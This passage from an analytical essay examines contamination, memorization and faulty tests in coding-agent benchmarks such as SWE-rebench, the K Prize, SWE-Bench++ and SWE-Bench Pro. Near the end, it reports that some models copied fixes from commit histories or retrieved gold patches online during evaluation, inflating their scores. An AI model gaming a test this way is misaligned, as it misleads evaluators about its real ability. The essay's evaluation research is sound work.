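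Claude Opus 4.6's published error for February is 0.66 points. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs, six in only some runs, and 17 in none. These results give a full standard error of about 6 points, nine times the published one, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 77%. The five runs took 285 attempts in total. Running 285 different tasks once each would have cut the error to about 2.8 points, but it would not have measured how reliably the model solves a given task.

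The ranking is less uncertain than the scores, because a hard set of tasks lowers every model's score. The uncertainty in the gap between two models depends on how many tasks only one of them solves. If one model solves five tasks that another fails, and fails three that the other solves, it leads by two of the 57 tasks, or 3.5 points. The standard error of that lead is about √8/57, or 5 points. Only 5.3 points separate first place from tenth on the February leaderboard, so the order of the top ten is weak evidence of which models are better.

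Such gaps can disappear quickly, as happened with the two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its January commentary, Nebius wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5, by 43.8% to 37.9%. In February, K2.5 was ahead by about a point.

The February scores may not all cover exactly the same tasks. The pass@5 figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-codex and GPT-5.3-codex each correspond to a whole number of solved tasks out of 56, but not out of 57.

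Combining tasks from several months would reduce the standard error. In June, Andriushchenko (2026) published a package of 860 leaderboard tasks, sorted by month. On a set that large, the standard error of a score is at most 1.7 points. But most of those tasks are older than recent models, so those models' scores would be flagged. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 600 unflagged tasks. At 50 tasks a month, collecting them would take a year, and Nebius stops testing many models sooner. Of the 97 entries on the leaderboard page, 63 have no score for February.

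### The K Prize: collecting the tasks after the deadline

SWE-rebench marks scores that might be contaminated. The K Prize, a competition that Andy Konwinski announced in December 2024, instead rules out contamination by requiring teams to submit their systems before the test exists. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity (Albergotti, 2024, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*).

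*konwinski prize* (Konwinski, 2024) describes a contest meant to show how SWE-bench's leaderboard would look if nobody could train on its published test set or on the repositories' fixes. Teams enter through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and may use only open-source code and open-weight models. After the deadline, the organizers collect new GitHub issues with an adapted version of SWE-bench's pipeline and run the submitted systems on them. The first system to score above 90% wins $1 million.

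The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, said the first prize winners would be announced on 11 June and barred new submissions until then. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won $50,000 with a score of 7.5%, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

Digital Watch presents the low K Prize score as that of "top AI models", but the rules excluded closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the strongest at the time. The score also does not measure how much contamination had inflated SWE-bench results, because the K Prize tasks may have been harder or more often faulty.

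Konwinski said in March 2025 that a next phase was already in preparation. The terms of service for his research institute, Laude, still list the K Prize website as a place for coding competitions, but neither source gives a result for a second round.

The design gives strong protection against contamination, provided that the organizers use only fixes written after the deadline. No one has to trust a stated training cutoff, and neither the model nor the scaffold can change once the tasks appear. But results arrive months after the systems are finished, when newer models are already available. A model released after the deadline can't join the round, and the tasks can't be reused in another round once they are public. Developers of closed models would also have to hand over their weights, or the organizers would have to trust that a copy on the developers' own servers stays frozen.

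SWE-rebench can offer the same guarantee for open-weight models without a competition. Published weights are as fixed as a K Prize entry, so any task created after their release is safe from contamination. Nebius can test the model on those tasks as soon as they are ready, add closed models for comparison, and flag scores when the dates don't rule out contamination.

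## SWE-Bench++ and SWE-rebench V2: many languages, and tasks that also serve as training data

SWE-rebench's first pipeline handled only Python. In December 2025, *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) described a pipeline for 11 languages, developed at the AI company Turing. In February 2026, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) described Nebius's pipeline for 20. Both teams offer their tasks for training as well as testing. A model may therefore have trained on thousands of similar tasks before it is tested on a new one, and the new task's date doesn't show whether it has.

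### What changes with more languages

Like RepoLaunch, the setup agent in SWE-rebench V2 adds commands that rebuild projects in compiled languages after each patch. Without these commands, the tests would test the old build, and even the gold patch would appear to fail. Each language also has its own build tools, such as Maven and Gradle for Java or Cargo for Rust.

The test results are harder to standardise. A pipeline must record which individual tests passed, and every test runner reports this differently. Go's prints a line starting with "--- PASS" or "--- FAIL" for each test. Elixir's usual runner lists every test by name, passed or failed, and gives the failures in a separate numbered list. A parser (the program that extracts the results) would record every failure as a pass if it read only the first list. In Scala, the order and even the names of tests can change between runs, so Badertdinov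 and colleagues prefer structured report files to the text on the screen.

### SWE-Bench++

In the first of its four stages, SWE-Bench++ collects pull requests that meet SWE-bench's conditions. They come from active repositories with more than 100 stars and 10,000 lines of code.

In the second stage, a language model builds the environment by filling in a human-written template for each programming language with details such as the language version and installation commands. If the build fails, the model reads the error and tries again, up to five times. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this method produced 2.37 times as many working environments as SetUpAgent, an earlier system that extracts commands from a project's documentation.

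The third stage runs the tests on three versions of the project: the original code, the original code with the new tests, and the code with the whole pull request applied. For ordinary bugs, comparing the last two reveals the fail-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. Tests for feature requests often call functions that don't exist yet, which in a language such as Java stops the tests from compiling. SWE-bench's pipeline would discard such a task. SWE-Bench++ takes the failed build as a sign that the feature was missing, and counts the new tests that pass once the pull request is applied as fail-to-pass tests.

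When the build fails, the pipeline assumes that the new tests would have failed too, but the failed build shows only that a name was missing. Some of the tests may check behaviour that already worked and would have passed if they had compiled. Still, the method widens the range of tasks. In a sample of 488, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

SWE-Bench++ uses fixed parsers for common test runners and has a language model write a parser for any other runner. It checks each new parser by deliberately making a test fail and seeing whether the parser reports the failure. Without the model-written parsers, the final collection would be about 16% smaller.

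The last stage checks quality. It builds each environment three times and runs the gold patch three times, keeping only tasks with consistent results. A language model then rates the clarity of the issue and how well the tests match it. If the only mismatch is a name that the tests require but the issue doesn't state, the pipeline adds the function's signature (its name and inputs) to the task description.

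Wang and colleagues report that 93–95% of the tasks these automatic reviewers flagged had real problems, close to the 96% for senior human reviewers. But the published rates all fit a sample of 216 problematic tasks and 26 sound ones, where a reviewer that flagged every task would have reached 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 199 of the problematic tasks but also flagged 16 of the sound ones. GPT-5 flagged only four sound tasks but missed 136 problematic ones.

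Another check examines tasks that strong models fail and removes those where a crashed tool or a vague description caused the failure. It doesn't examine tasks that models pass, so it won't find tests that accept wrong answers.

Of 137,048 candidates, 28,513 (20.8%) had a working environment and readable test results, and 11,133 (8.1%), from 3,971 repositories, passed the quality checks. The success rate for environments was 38–41% for Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Ruby and PHP, but 27% for Java, 19% for Rust and about 10% for C, C++ and C#.

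On a sample of 1,782 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%, GPT-5 34.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.9% and GPT-4o 16.9%, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (pass@10). These totals don't match the scores for each language, which average 41.0% for Claude and 9.9% for GPT-4o when weighted by the number of tasks per language. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide.

### SWE-rebench V2

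Badertdinov and colleagues started with far more pull requests. Their first stage accounts for the first four rows of this table, and the next three stages for the rest:

| Step | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Pull request includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| It also resolves an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
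| Environment works and at least one test goes from fail to pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Test results are the same in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The second stage sets up the environments. An agent works out how to install each repository using its most recent task, and the pipeline reuses those instructions for the repository's other tasks. Model fees came to about $1,900, or six cents per finished task. RepoLaunch, which sets up every task separately, costs roughly $8 per accepted Python task. Reusing the instructions probably loses many older tasks, since old code often needs different packages.

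The agent also gets only one attempt per repository. In a trial on 103 tasks with known working setups, the best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 63% of the tasks, so allowing more attempts would yield many more tasks.

The third stage runs the tests with and without the gold patch, and the fourth removes unclear issues. Three language models rate each issue, and a task stays only if all three find the issue adequate. Badertdinov and colleagues tested possible filters against the human ratings collected for SWE-bench Verified. They chose a prompt that rarely flagged clear issues. Of the issues it flagged, 83% were unclear, but with a single model it found only 10% of the unclear ones.

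In the reported test of three models together, 88% of flagged issues were unclear, but the filter found only 6% of all unclear issues. The test can't have used the rule described for the pipeline, which rejects a task if any one model flags it, because that rule would catch at least as many unclear issues as the best model does alone. The low figure suggests that the tested filter rejected a task only when all three models flagged it. The error rate of the filter used in the pipeline is therefore unknown. With a simpler prompt, the models individually caught 24%, 18% and 10% of unclear issues, so together they could catch at most 52%, and many unclear issues have probably survived.

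The fifth stage labels the remaining faults. A language model reads the issue, the tests and the gold patch, and assigns one of eight codes:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The issue is clear and the tests match it |
| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of unrelated tests |
| B2 | The tests require names that the issue doesn't give |
| B3 | Essential information is available only through a web link |
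| B4 | The issue doesn't make the expected behaviour clear |
| B5 | The gold patch includes unrelated changes that the tests may require |
| B6 | The task needs specialist knowledge that the issue and repository don't supply |
| B7 | The gold patch itself contains tests |

To test the labels, Badertdinov and colleagues ran five models on A and B tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. With three attempts per task, the models solved 26% to 34% of the A tasks and 4% to 8% of the B tasks. The percentages are consistent with 50 tasks per group, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. But the B tasks could also be harder for legitimate reasons, and without a comparison with human judgements, the share of wrong labels is unknown.

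In a wider trial on 300 tasks in five languages, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score for a single attempt, 25.2%. It solved 36.1% of the Python tasks and 15.0% of the Go tasks. With 60 tasks per language, the Python and Go figures could each easily be off by ten points.

Nebius also released more than 120,000 tasks built from pull requests with no linked issue. A language model wrote the problem descriptions for these tasks after reading each pull request and its patch, so the descriptions could give away the answer. In a check of 509 descriptions, 23.0% revealed some implementation detail and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

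### The same tasks as training data

Badertdinov and colleagues built the collection mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task in its container and is rewarded if the tests pass. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to the reward. A benchmark task already includes the description, container and tests that this requires.

Other developers mine repositories in much the same way. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages, based mainly on pull requests and commits. The main reward follows SWE-bench's marking rule. Faults in the tests or containers do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from them. In an early sample, the container caused at least one failure in about 16% of practice attempts, which Kuaishou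 later reduced to below 2%.

The online retailer JD.com also collects issues and pull requests in 12 languages, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). The company fine-tunes its model on recordings of successful attempts, then includes coding-agent tasks in reinforcement learning. To order the problems from easy to hard, JD.com first has the model try each one ten times. Training starts with problems the model solves about 80% of the time and moves towards those it solves about 20% of the time.

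Some collections serve as both benchmark and training set. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) presents 100,000 tasks as the largest verified benchmark of its kind, and uses 25,000 of them to generate training data. Wang and colleagues make training examples from the SWE-Bench++ tasks that strong models fail. They give an agent hints taken from the gold patch, which raise its success rate on these tasks from zero to about 70%. They then remove the hints from the recordings of its runs. These hard tasks are also the most useful for comparing strong models, but they are no longer a fair test of a model trained on the recordings.

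### What a newer date doesn't rule out

A model's published cutoff may cover only pretraining and leave out later reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and code. Even if every practice task is older than the test, the practice tasks can still have a lot in common with the test tasks.

Any training on a project's older fixes teaches a model the project's conventions. Reinforcement learning teaches them more thoroughly, because the model repeatedly searches the same folders, runs the same test suite and receives rewards for solutions that fit the project. This practice may help it guess a name or error message that a hidden test requires.

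Training tasks can also match a benchmark's format. Kuaishou trains on issues that a model has rewritten as a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of the interfaces, the three parts of a SWE-Bench Pro task. The resulting model, KAT-Coder-V2.5, scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2%.

It also came second on a benchmark based on Kuaishou's internal development work. Its lead over GLM-5.2 was about three points on both tests, but its leads over GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 shrank from nearly seven points to about four. These results are weak evidence about the effect of familiar formats, because the competitors may have had similar training and Kuaishou's internal test may favour its own model.

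During training, Kuaishou varies the tool names, the command formats and the way the scaffold shortens long conversations, so that the model doesn't depend on one scaffold. This should make the model more adaptable, but it doesn't change the repositories or the kind of tests.

### Separating skill from familiarity

The closest experiment uses fine-tuning on recorded attempts rather than reinforcement learning. In *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model made changes to Django, starting from randomly chosen functions, and described each change. It then tried to reproduce each change from the description. A smaller model, Qwen 3-32B, learned from the recordings. The researchers varied the share of recordings that came from Django while keeping the total fixed.

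After training on 8,000 Django recordings, the model resolved 52.2% of the 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. None of those recordings used the benchmark's issues. When trained on general recordings from other projects, the model still scored below its teacher after 16,000. With 1,500 recordings of either kind, training on Django gave better results, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

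Familiarity may not fully explain the result, though. Shen and colleagues took the training code from five points in Django's history, spread between the earliest and latest benchmark tasks. The later versions already contain the fixes for earlier tasks, so the model may have seen some of the corrected code. Using only versions from before the first benchmark task would have avoided this.

In the disguise experiment from *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, GPT-5.4 mini needed 76% more steps per task on the disguised SWE-bench Verified, but only 8% more on the disguised newer tasks, which came from SWE-rebench. This further suggests that the model knew SWE-bench's projects better, but that knowledge could have come from either pretraining or later practice.

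There is also evidence that the skills learned from SWE-Bench++ carry over to new projects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested it on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. With about 5,000 recordings from SWE-smith, whose tasks come from bugs inserted into working code, the model solved five. Adding 145 SWE-Bench++ recordings raised this to 11, and adding 800 raised it to 20. The increase from five to 11 could be chance, but the increase from five to 20 is about three standard errors. Familiarity with the repositories can't explain the gain, because none of the SWE-Bench++ training tasks came from the benchmark's repositories. The model had solved none of the tasks before any fine-tuning, so part of what it learned may have been how to operate the scaffold.

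Training a model on the languages it will be tested on may matter less than expected. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) compares copies of one model, each trained on 11,000 recordings from a different source. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has no Python tasks, the copy trained on the original, Python-only SWE-rebench scored 59.0%, and the copy trained on the multi-language SWE-rebench V2 scored 54.0%. The difference is only slightly more than one standard error, but it gives no sign that training on more languages helped.

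None of these experiments measures familiarity from reinforcement learning. Badertdinov and colleagues did no such training themselves, citing the infrastructure it would require. A suitable experiment would divide repositories into two groups, A and B, train one copy of a model on each, and test both on new tasks from both groups. If s<sub>AB</sub> is the score of the copy trained on A and tested on B, the average advantage of familiar repositories is

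f = ½[(s<sub>AA</sub> − s<sub>BA</sub>) + (s<sub>BB</sub> − s<sub>AB</sub>)].

Each difference compares two copies on the same tasks, so it doesn't matter if one group is harder. With s<sub>0A</sub> and s<sub>0B</sub> as the scores before training, the gain that carries over to unfamiliar repositories is

g = ½[(s<sub>BA</sub> − s<sub>0A</sub>) + (s<sub>AB</sub> − s<sub>0B</sub>)].

Suppose the original model scores 30% on both groups, the copy trained on A scores 45% on A and 40% on B, and the copy trained on B scores 38% on A and 44% on B. Familiarity would add 5.5 points, and the wider gain would be 9 points. The wider gain would still include practice with the task format, and measuring that part separately would require a third set of tasks in a different format.

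### Rules for keeping training and test tasks apart

The most common safeguard is to remove individual benchmark tasks from the training set. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes 45,300 training tasks from 12,800 repositories, with tasks already in SWE-rebench or SWE-bench Verified filtered out. This prevents training on the benchmark tasks themselves but allows training on other fixes from the same projects.

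Excluding whole repositories from training is stricter. Jimenez and colleagues did this for SWE-Llama in 2023, and Wang and colleagues did it for their fine-tuning experiment. As benchmarks grow, this rules out more training data. Excluding all 3,971 repositories in SWE-Bench++ would remove a large supply of useful tasks.

Developers can also publish the overlap between their training repositories and those used in benchmarks. *MindForge* (2026) compares its 562 training repositories with those in several benchmarks and finds five in common, which account for 17 test tasks. The model solved 11 of the 17 before training and 12 after. Seventeen tasks are too few to rule out a benefit from the overlap, but anyone with a list like this can recalculate the score without the affected tasks.

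Some datasets come with only a statement of their intended use. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) accompanies a corrected version of the SWE-Gym tasks, meant for training and for research on faulty rewards, not for evaluation.

Wang and colleagues test each model on SWE-Bench++ using only pull requests dated after the model's published cutoff. JD.com describes filtering benchmark text out of its web data but describes no equivalent filter for its coding tasks. Kuaishou removes the commit history from its training containers so that the model can't look up the answer, but it reports no rule for excluding benchmark repositories. Outside evaluators can select tasks that are new to a model, but they can't tell whether the projects are also new to it unless its developer publishes the repositories used in training.

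## SWE-Bench Pro: licences and private code as protection

Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, tried to avoid contamination by using code that developers would be unwilling or unable to train on. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes some tasks from public projects with copyleft licences and others from private code that Scale AI acquired. These tasks can be old, so the benchmark doesn't need a steady supply of new ones, but it does depend on developers respecting the licences and on the private code staying private.

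### Three sets of tasks

A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, don't require this. Deng and colleagues argue that copyleft terms create a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data.

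The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Copyleft projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other copyleft projects | Neither, so far |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code | Scores only |

The held-out set is meant to detect overfitting. A model that did much better on the public set than on the held-out set would probably have trained on the published tasks. The comparison wouldn't reveal training on copyleft code in general, because the held-out projects are also on the open web. To detect that, Scale AI needs the commercial set, whose code came from startups, including some that Scale AI had bought and some that its employees had founded.

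The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average gold patch has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Engineers built the environments by hand, and reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task.

### Descriptions written by people

SWE-bench copies its problem statements from GitHub issues. SWE-Bench Pro starts from pairs of consecutive commits, many of which have little explanation, so people write the problem statements. In one case, the programmer had written only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten version is a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour.

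Each description also lists requirements for behaviour that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message. Where the tests call new functions or classes, an "interface" section gives their names, inputs and locations. This should prevent faults like the one in SWE-bench Verified where the task description didn't mention `get_annotation`.

When models received only the problem statement, without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably part of the reason, but the lists also specify what to build and where to put it, which makes the work easier.

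One task adds Google Books as a source of book data for the website Open Library. Its description runs to 6,008 characters and contains about 39 code symbols. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, presents it as an example of an over-specified task, since senior engineers usually work from much shorter requests. But as long as fixed tests grade the solutions, a shorter description would leave out more of what those tests require.

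Rewriting the descriptions probably does little to stop models from relying on memory. In the disguise experiment on SWE-bench Verified, rewording the issues hardly affected scores.

### The launch scores

At launch, GPT-5 had the highest score on the public set, 23.3%, and no model scored above 17.8% on the commercial set. Deng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that business code is more complex. Contamination of the public set would also produce such a gap.

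The difference of 5.5 points could also be due to chance. Its standard error is 2.8 points based on the number of tasks alone, but the true uncertainty is larger because scores vary greatly between repositories. In some public repositories every model scored below 10%, while in others some models scored above 50%. With 11 repositories in one set and 18 in the other, a few unusually hard projects could account for the gap.

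The public scores were also low because each attempt was limited to 50 turns and $2. With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5 failed 541 tasks and never submitted a patch in 394 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under these limits and 42.7% without the $2 cap. Comparing the launch scores with later ones therefore exaggerates how much models have improved.

### Do the licences keep code out of training data?

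There is little evidence that copyleft licences keep code out of training data. Deng and colleagues argue from the terms of the licences and don't test whether model developers act on them. Copyleft conditions apply to works derived from the code, and a developer who believes that a trained model isn't such a work has little legal reason to leave the code out. The licence on a project's code also doesn't restrict training on blog posts that explain a fix.

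Some people who build training sets filter by licence. The first SWE-rebench collection, intended mainly for training, included only repositories with permissive licences. But Pylint, one of the projects in SWE-bench, is under the GPL. *BenchChecker* (Wu et al.) found that every closed model it tested appeared to have seen all the repositories, so the GPL doesn't seem to have kept Pylint's code out of their training data.

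In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had also run its contamination probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers partly for this reason.

The result is encouraging, but the licences may not be the cause. A gold patch of 107 lines in four files is much harder to reproduce than the two-line Django fix that GPT-5.2 had memorised. The benchmark had also been public for only about five months, so fewer copies of it were in circulation. To isolate the effect of the licences, OpenAI would have had to probe permissively licensed tasks of similar size, age and popularity.

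Developers have since reported more signs of memorization. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic's memorization screens for Claude Opus 4.7 also flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

Private code is better protected because model developers can't collect it from the web. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so if the commercial set contains faulty tests, as the public set does, only Scale AI can find them. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the private code to its developer's servers, so the protection depends on the developer not training on that code.

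Private code is also expensive to obtain, so such benchmarks tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks that use code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%. Each system appears to have attempted every task eight times, but with only ten tasks, the standard error could still be as high as 15 points.

### OpenAI's audit

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro that it had made five months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, from which the company estimated that about 30% were broken.

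An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the repository so that they could check whether a missing detail was clear from the surrounding code. A researcher read the agents' summaries, made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five software engineers assessed each task, forming an opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

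OpenAI divides the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details of one particular solution that the description doesn't mention.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

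The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of fault type in 74% of cases, and they often found several faults in one task. The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

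The true share of broken tasks could well be above 30%, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Since the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, it was probably better at finding tests that reject good answers than tests that accept bad ones. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them or calculate scores that exclude the broken tasks.

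OpenAI also had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder reported that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on other coding tests. (Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from commit histories.) Still, later audits by other groups also found many faulty tasks.

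OpenAI didn't recommend a replacement. It called instead for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Other audits and Scale AI's repair

Aggarwal and Hu also ran their two-model check for overly strict tests on all 731 public tasks. Both models flagged 258 of them, or 35%, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The problem was severe in 115 of the 258. For example, a test might depend on a private function or on how the programmer had organized the code.

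The true share may be higher, because the two models miss some faulty tasks. They caught 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a test sample that another team had repaired for overly narrow tests. Their 4% rate of false flags comes only from SWE-bench Verified. If both rates apply to the whole public set, the share q of tasks with overly strict tests satisfies

0.78q + 0.04(1 − q) = 0.353,

which gives a q of about 42%. With a false-flag rate of 10%, it would be about 37%. These figures include tasks in which only an unusual solution would fail, so they don't mean that 42% of the tasks are impossible.

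Scale AI released a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs 391 of the 731 tasks and removes 89, leaving 642. AI agents compared the task descriptions with the tests and gold patches, and a language model examined failed attempts to decide whether the task or the model attempting it was at fault. Twenty-three software engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks.

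| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little, or the wrong things | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the public set, but many of them were probably usable before the changes. For 223 of them, Dan and colleagues changed only the grading files, often so that a script would run only the relevant tests instead of the whole repository's. The 156 tasks in the first two rows, 21% of the public set, are closer to what OpenAI meant by strict tests and bad descriptions.

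Some of the grading faults did affect scores. When a model correctly updated a sample file that the hidden tests also changed, the old grading program couldn't apply the test patch and marked the answer wrong. This happened in 44 runs by two models.

Dan and colleagues corrected task descriptions but didn't change tests to fit them. They removed a task if a test checked an arbitrary detail of the gold patch that the description couldn't state without giving away the solution. To check each corrected description, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text, and Scale AI accepted the correction only if that solution passed. This is a better check than the usual one, which relies on the gold patch alone.

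On the repaired set, with internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four tasks (99.4%), and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved two fewer (99.1%). Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, still resolved 87.2%. Scale AI also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four systems.

The repair therefore made the benchmark fairer but left it too easy for the best models. It also did nothing to keep the fixes out of training data. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models and that blocking internet access doesn't prevent memorization.

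### How can a model score 80% if a quarter of the tasks are unfair?

According to OpenAI, the best score on the original public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is too low because of the limits on turns and cost, and the 80.3% looks too high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks.

Low-coverage tests don't reject correct answers, so the comparison has to exclude them. That leaves about 170 unfair tasks (23.3%) by the agents' count and 180 (24.7%) by the engineers'. The figures are approximate because a task can have more than one fault. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. Even if it solved every fair task, it must have passed at least 26 of the unfair ones by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

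The real number is probably higher, since no model of the time was likely to solve every fair task. Rearranging the formula used for SWE-bench Verified, with b as the number of unfair tasks, S as the score and g as the share of the other tasks solved, gives the share of unfair tasks that the model passes:

f = [731S − (731 − b)g]/b.

This table gives f for three scores, using 170 and 180 for b. Two of the scores are results for Claude Opus 4.8 from the coding-tool company Cursor, as reported by Hyrax (2026). For the lower one, Cursor sealed the commit history and restricted internet access so that the model couldn't easily look up the fix.

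| Score | Tasks failed | Unfair tasks passed, if g is 95% | Unfair tasks passed, if g is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0% (Opus 4.8, access restricted) | 197 | 0–6% | 24–27% |
| 80.3% (best score given by OpenAI) | 144 | 32–35% | 55–57% |
| 87.1% (Opus 4.8, access open) | 94 | 61–63% | 84–85% |

Part of the answer is that a model can pass a strict test by happening to make the same choice as the original programmer, as on SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 submissions to that benchmark resolved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the rest. At those rates, a model would score 74–75% on SWE-Bench Pro. A score of 73% is therefore unsurprising, but a model that scores 80.3% must be better than those submissions on fair tasks, unfair tasks or both.

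Retrieval probably explains much of the difference between 73.0% with restricted access and 87.1% with open access. A copied gold patch passes even an unfair test, because the test was written for that patch, so copying should help most on unfair tasks. If Opus 4.8 solved 88% of the fair tasks in both conditions, it would have passed about a quarter of the unfair ones with restricted access and 84–85% with open access.

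It is less clear whether retrieval contributed to the 80.3%, because OpenAI doesn't name the model or describe its access. Some earlier scores don't seem to have depended on retrieval. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested models with the commit history hidden and GitHub blocked. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% with OpenAI's scaffold, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

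Scores also depend on the scaffold. On Scale AI's own leaderboard, which gives every model the same scaffold, the best score in mid-2026 was about 59%, according to systems-analysis.ru's *SWE-bench Pro*, while developers reported 70–80% with their own scaffolds. A model that scores 59% fails about 300 tasks, and these could include all the unfair ones.

Models can also infer unstated details from a project's conventions. This helps explain how they pass some of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, because their two judges never saw the repositories. It should matter less for the tasks OpenAI counted, since its agents looked for such clues before calling a task broken.

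Memory is the hardest explanation to measure, because blocking the internet doesn't affect it. The Opus 4.8 result with restricted access suggests a rough limit on its effect. If the model solved 88% of the fair tasks, then it solved only about a quarter of the unfair ones through memory, inference and luck combined.

Scale AI's repairs also suggest that systems often can't recall the missing detail from memory. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with corrected descriptions. For 18 of these, every system they had tried on the original version had failed. In one, the program had to list a Mac application called "Sample.app" as "Sample", but the description didn't say to remove the ending. Once it did, all five systems tested solved the task. With the new descriptions, all the strongest systems solved 15 of the 18. If they had remembered the original fixes, they should have passed more of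 these tasks before the corrections. The sample is biased towards this conclusion, though, because the audit found some of the faults by looking at failed attempts.

Scale AI could get a better estimate by running recent models on all three original sets with the same scaffold and no way to look up solutions. A higher score on the public set than on the held-out set would suggest models had learned from the published benchmark. A further drop on the commercial set could come from training on copyleft code, but also from harder projects or more broken tasks. To tell these apart, Scale AI would need to audit the private tasks as thoroughly as it now has the public ones.

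## Solutions that can be found during the test

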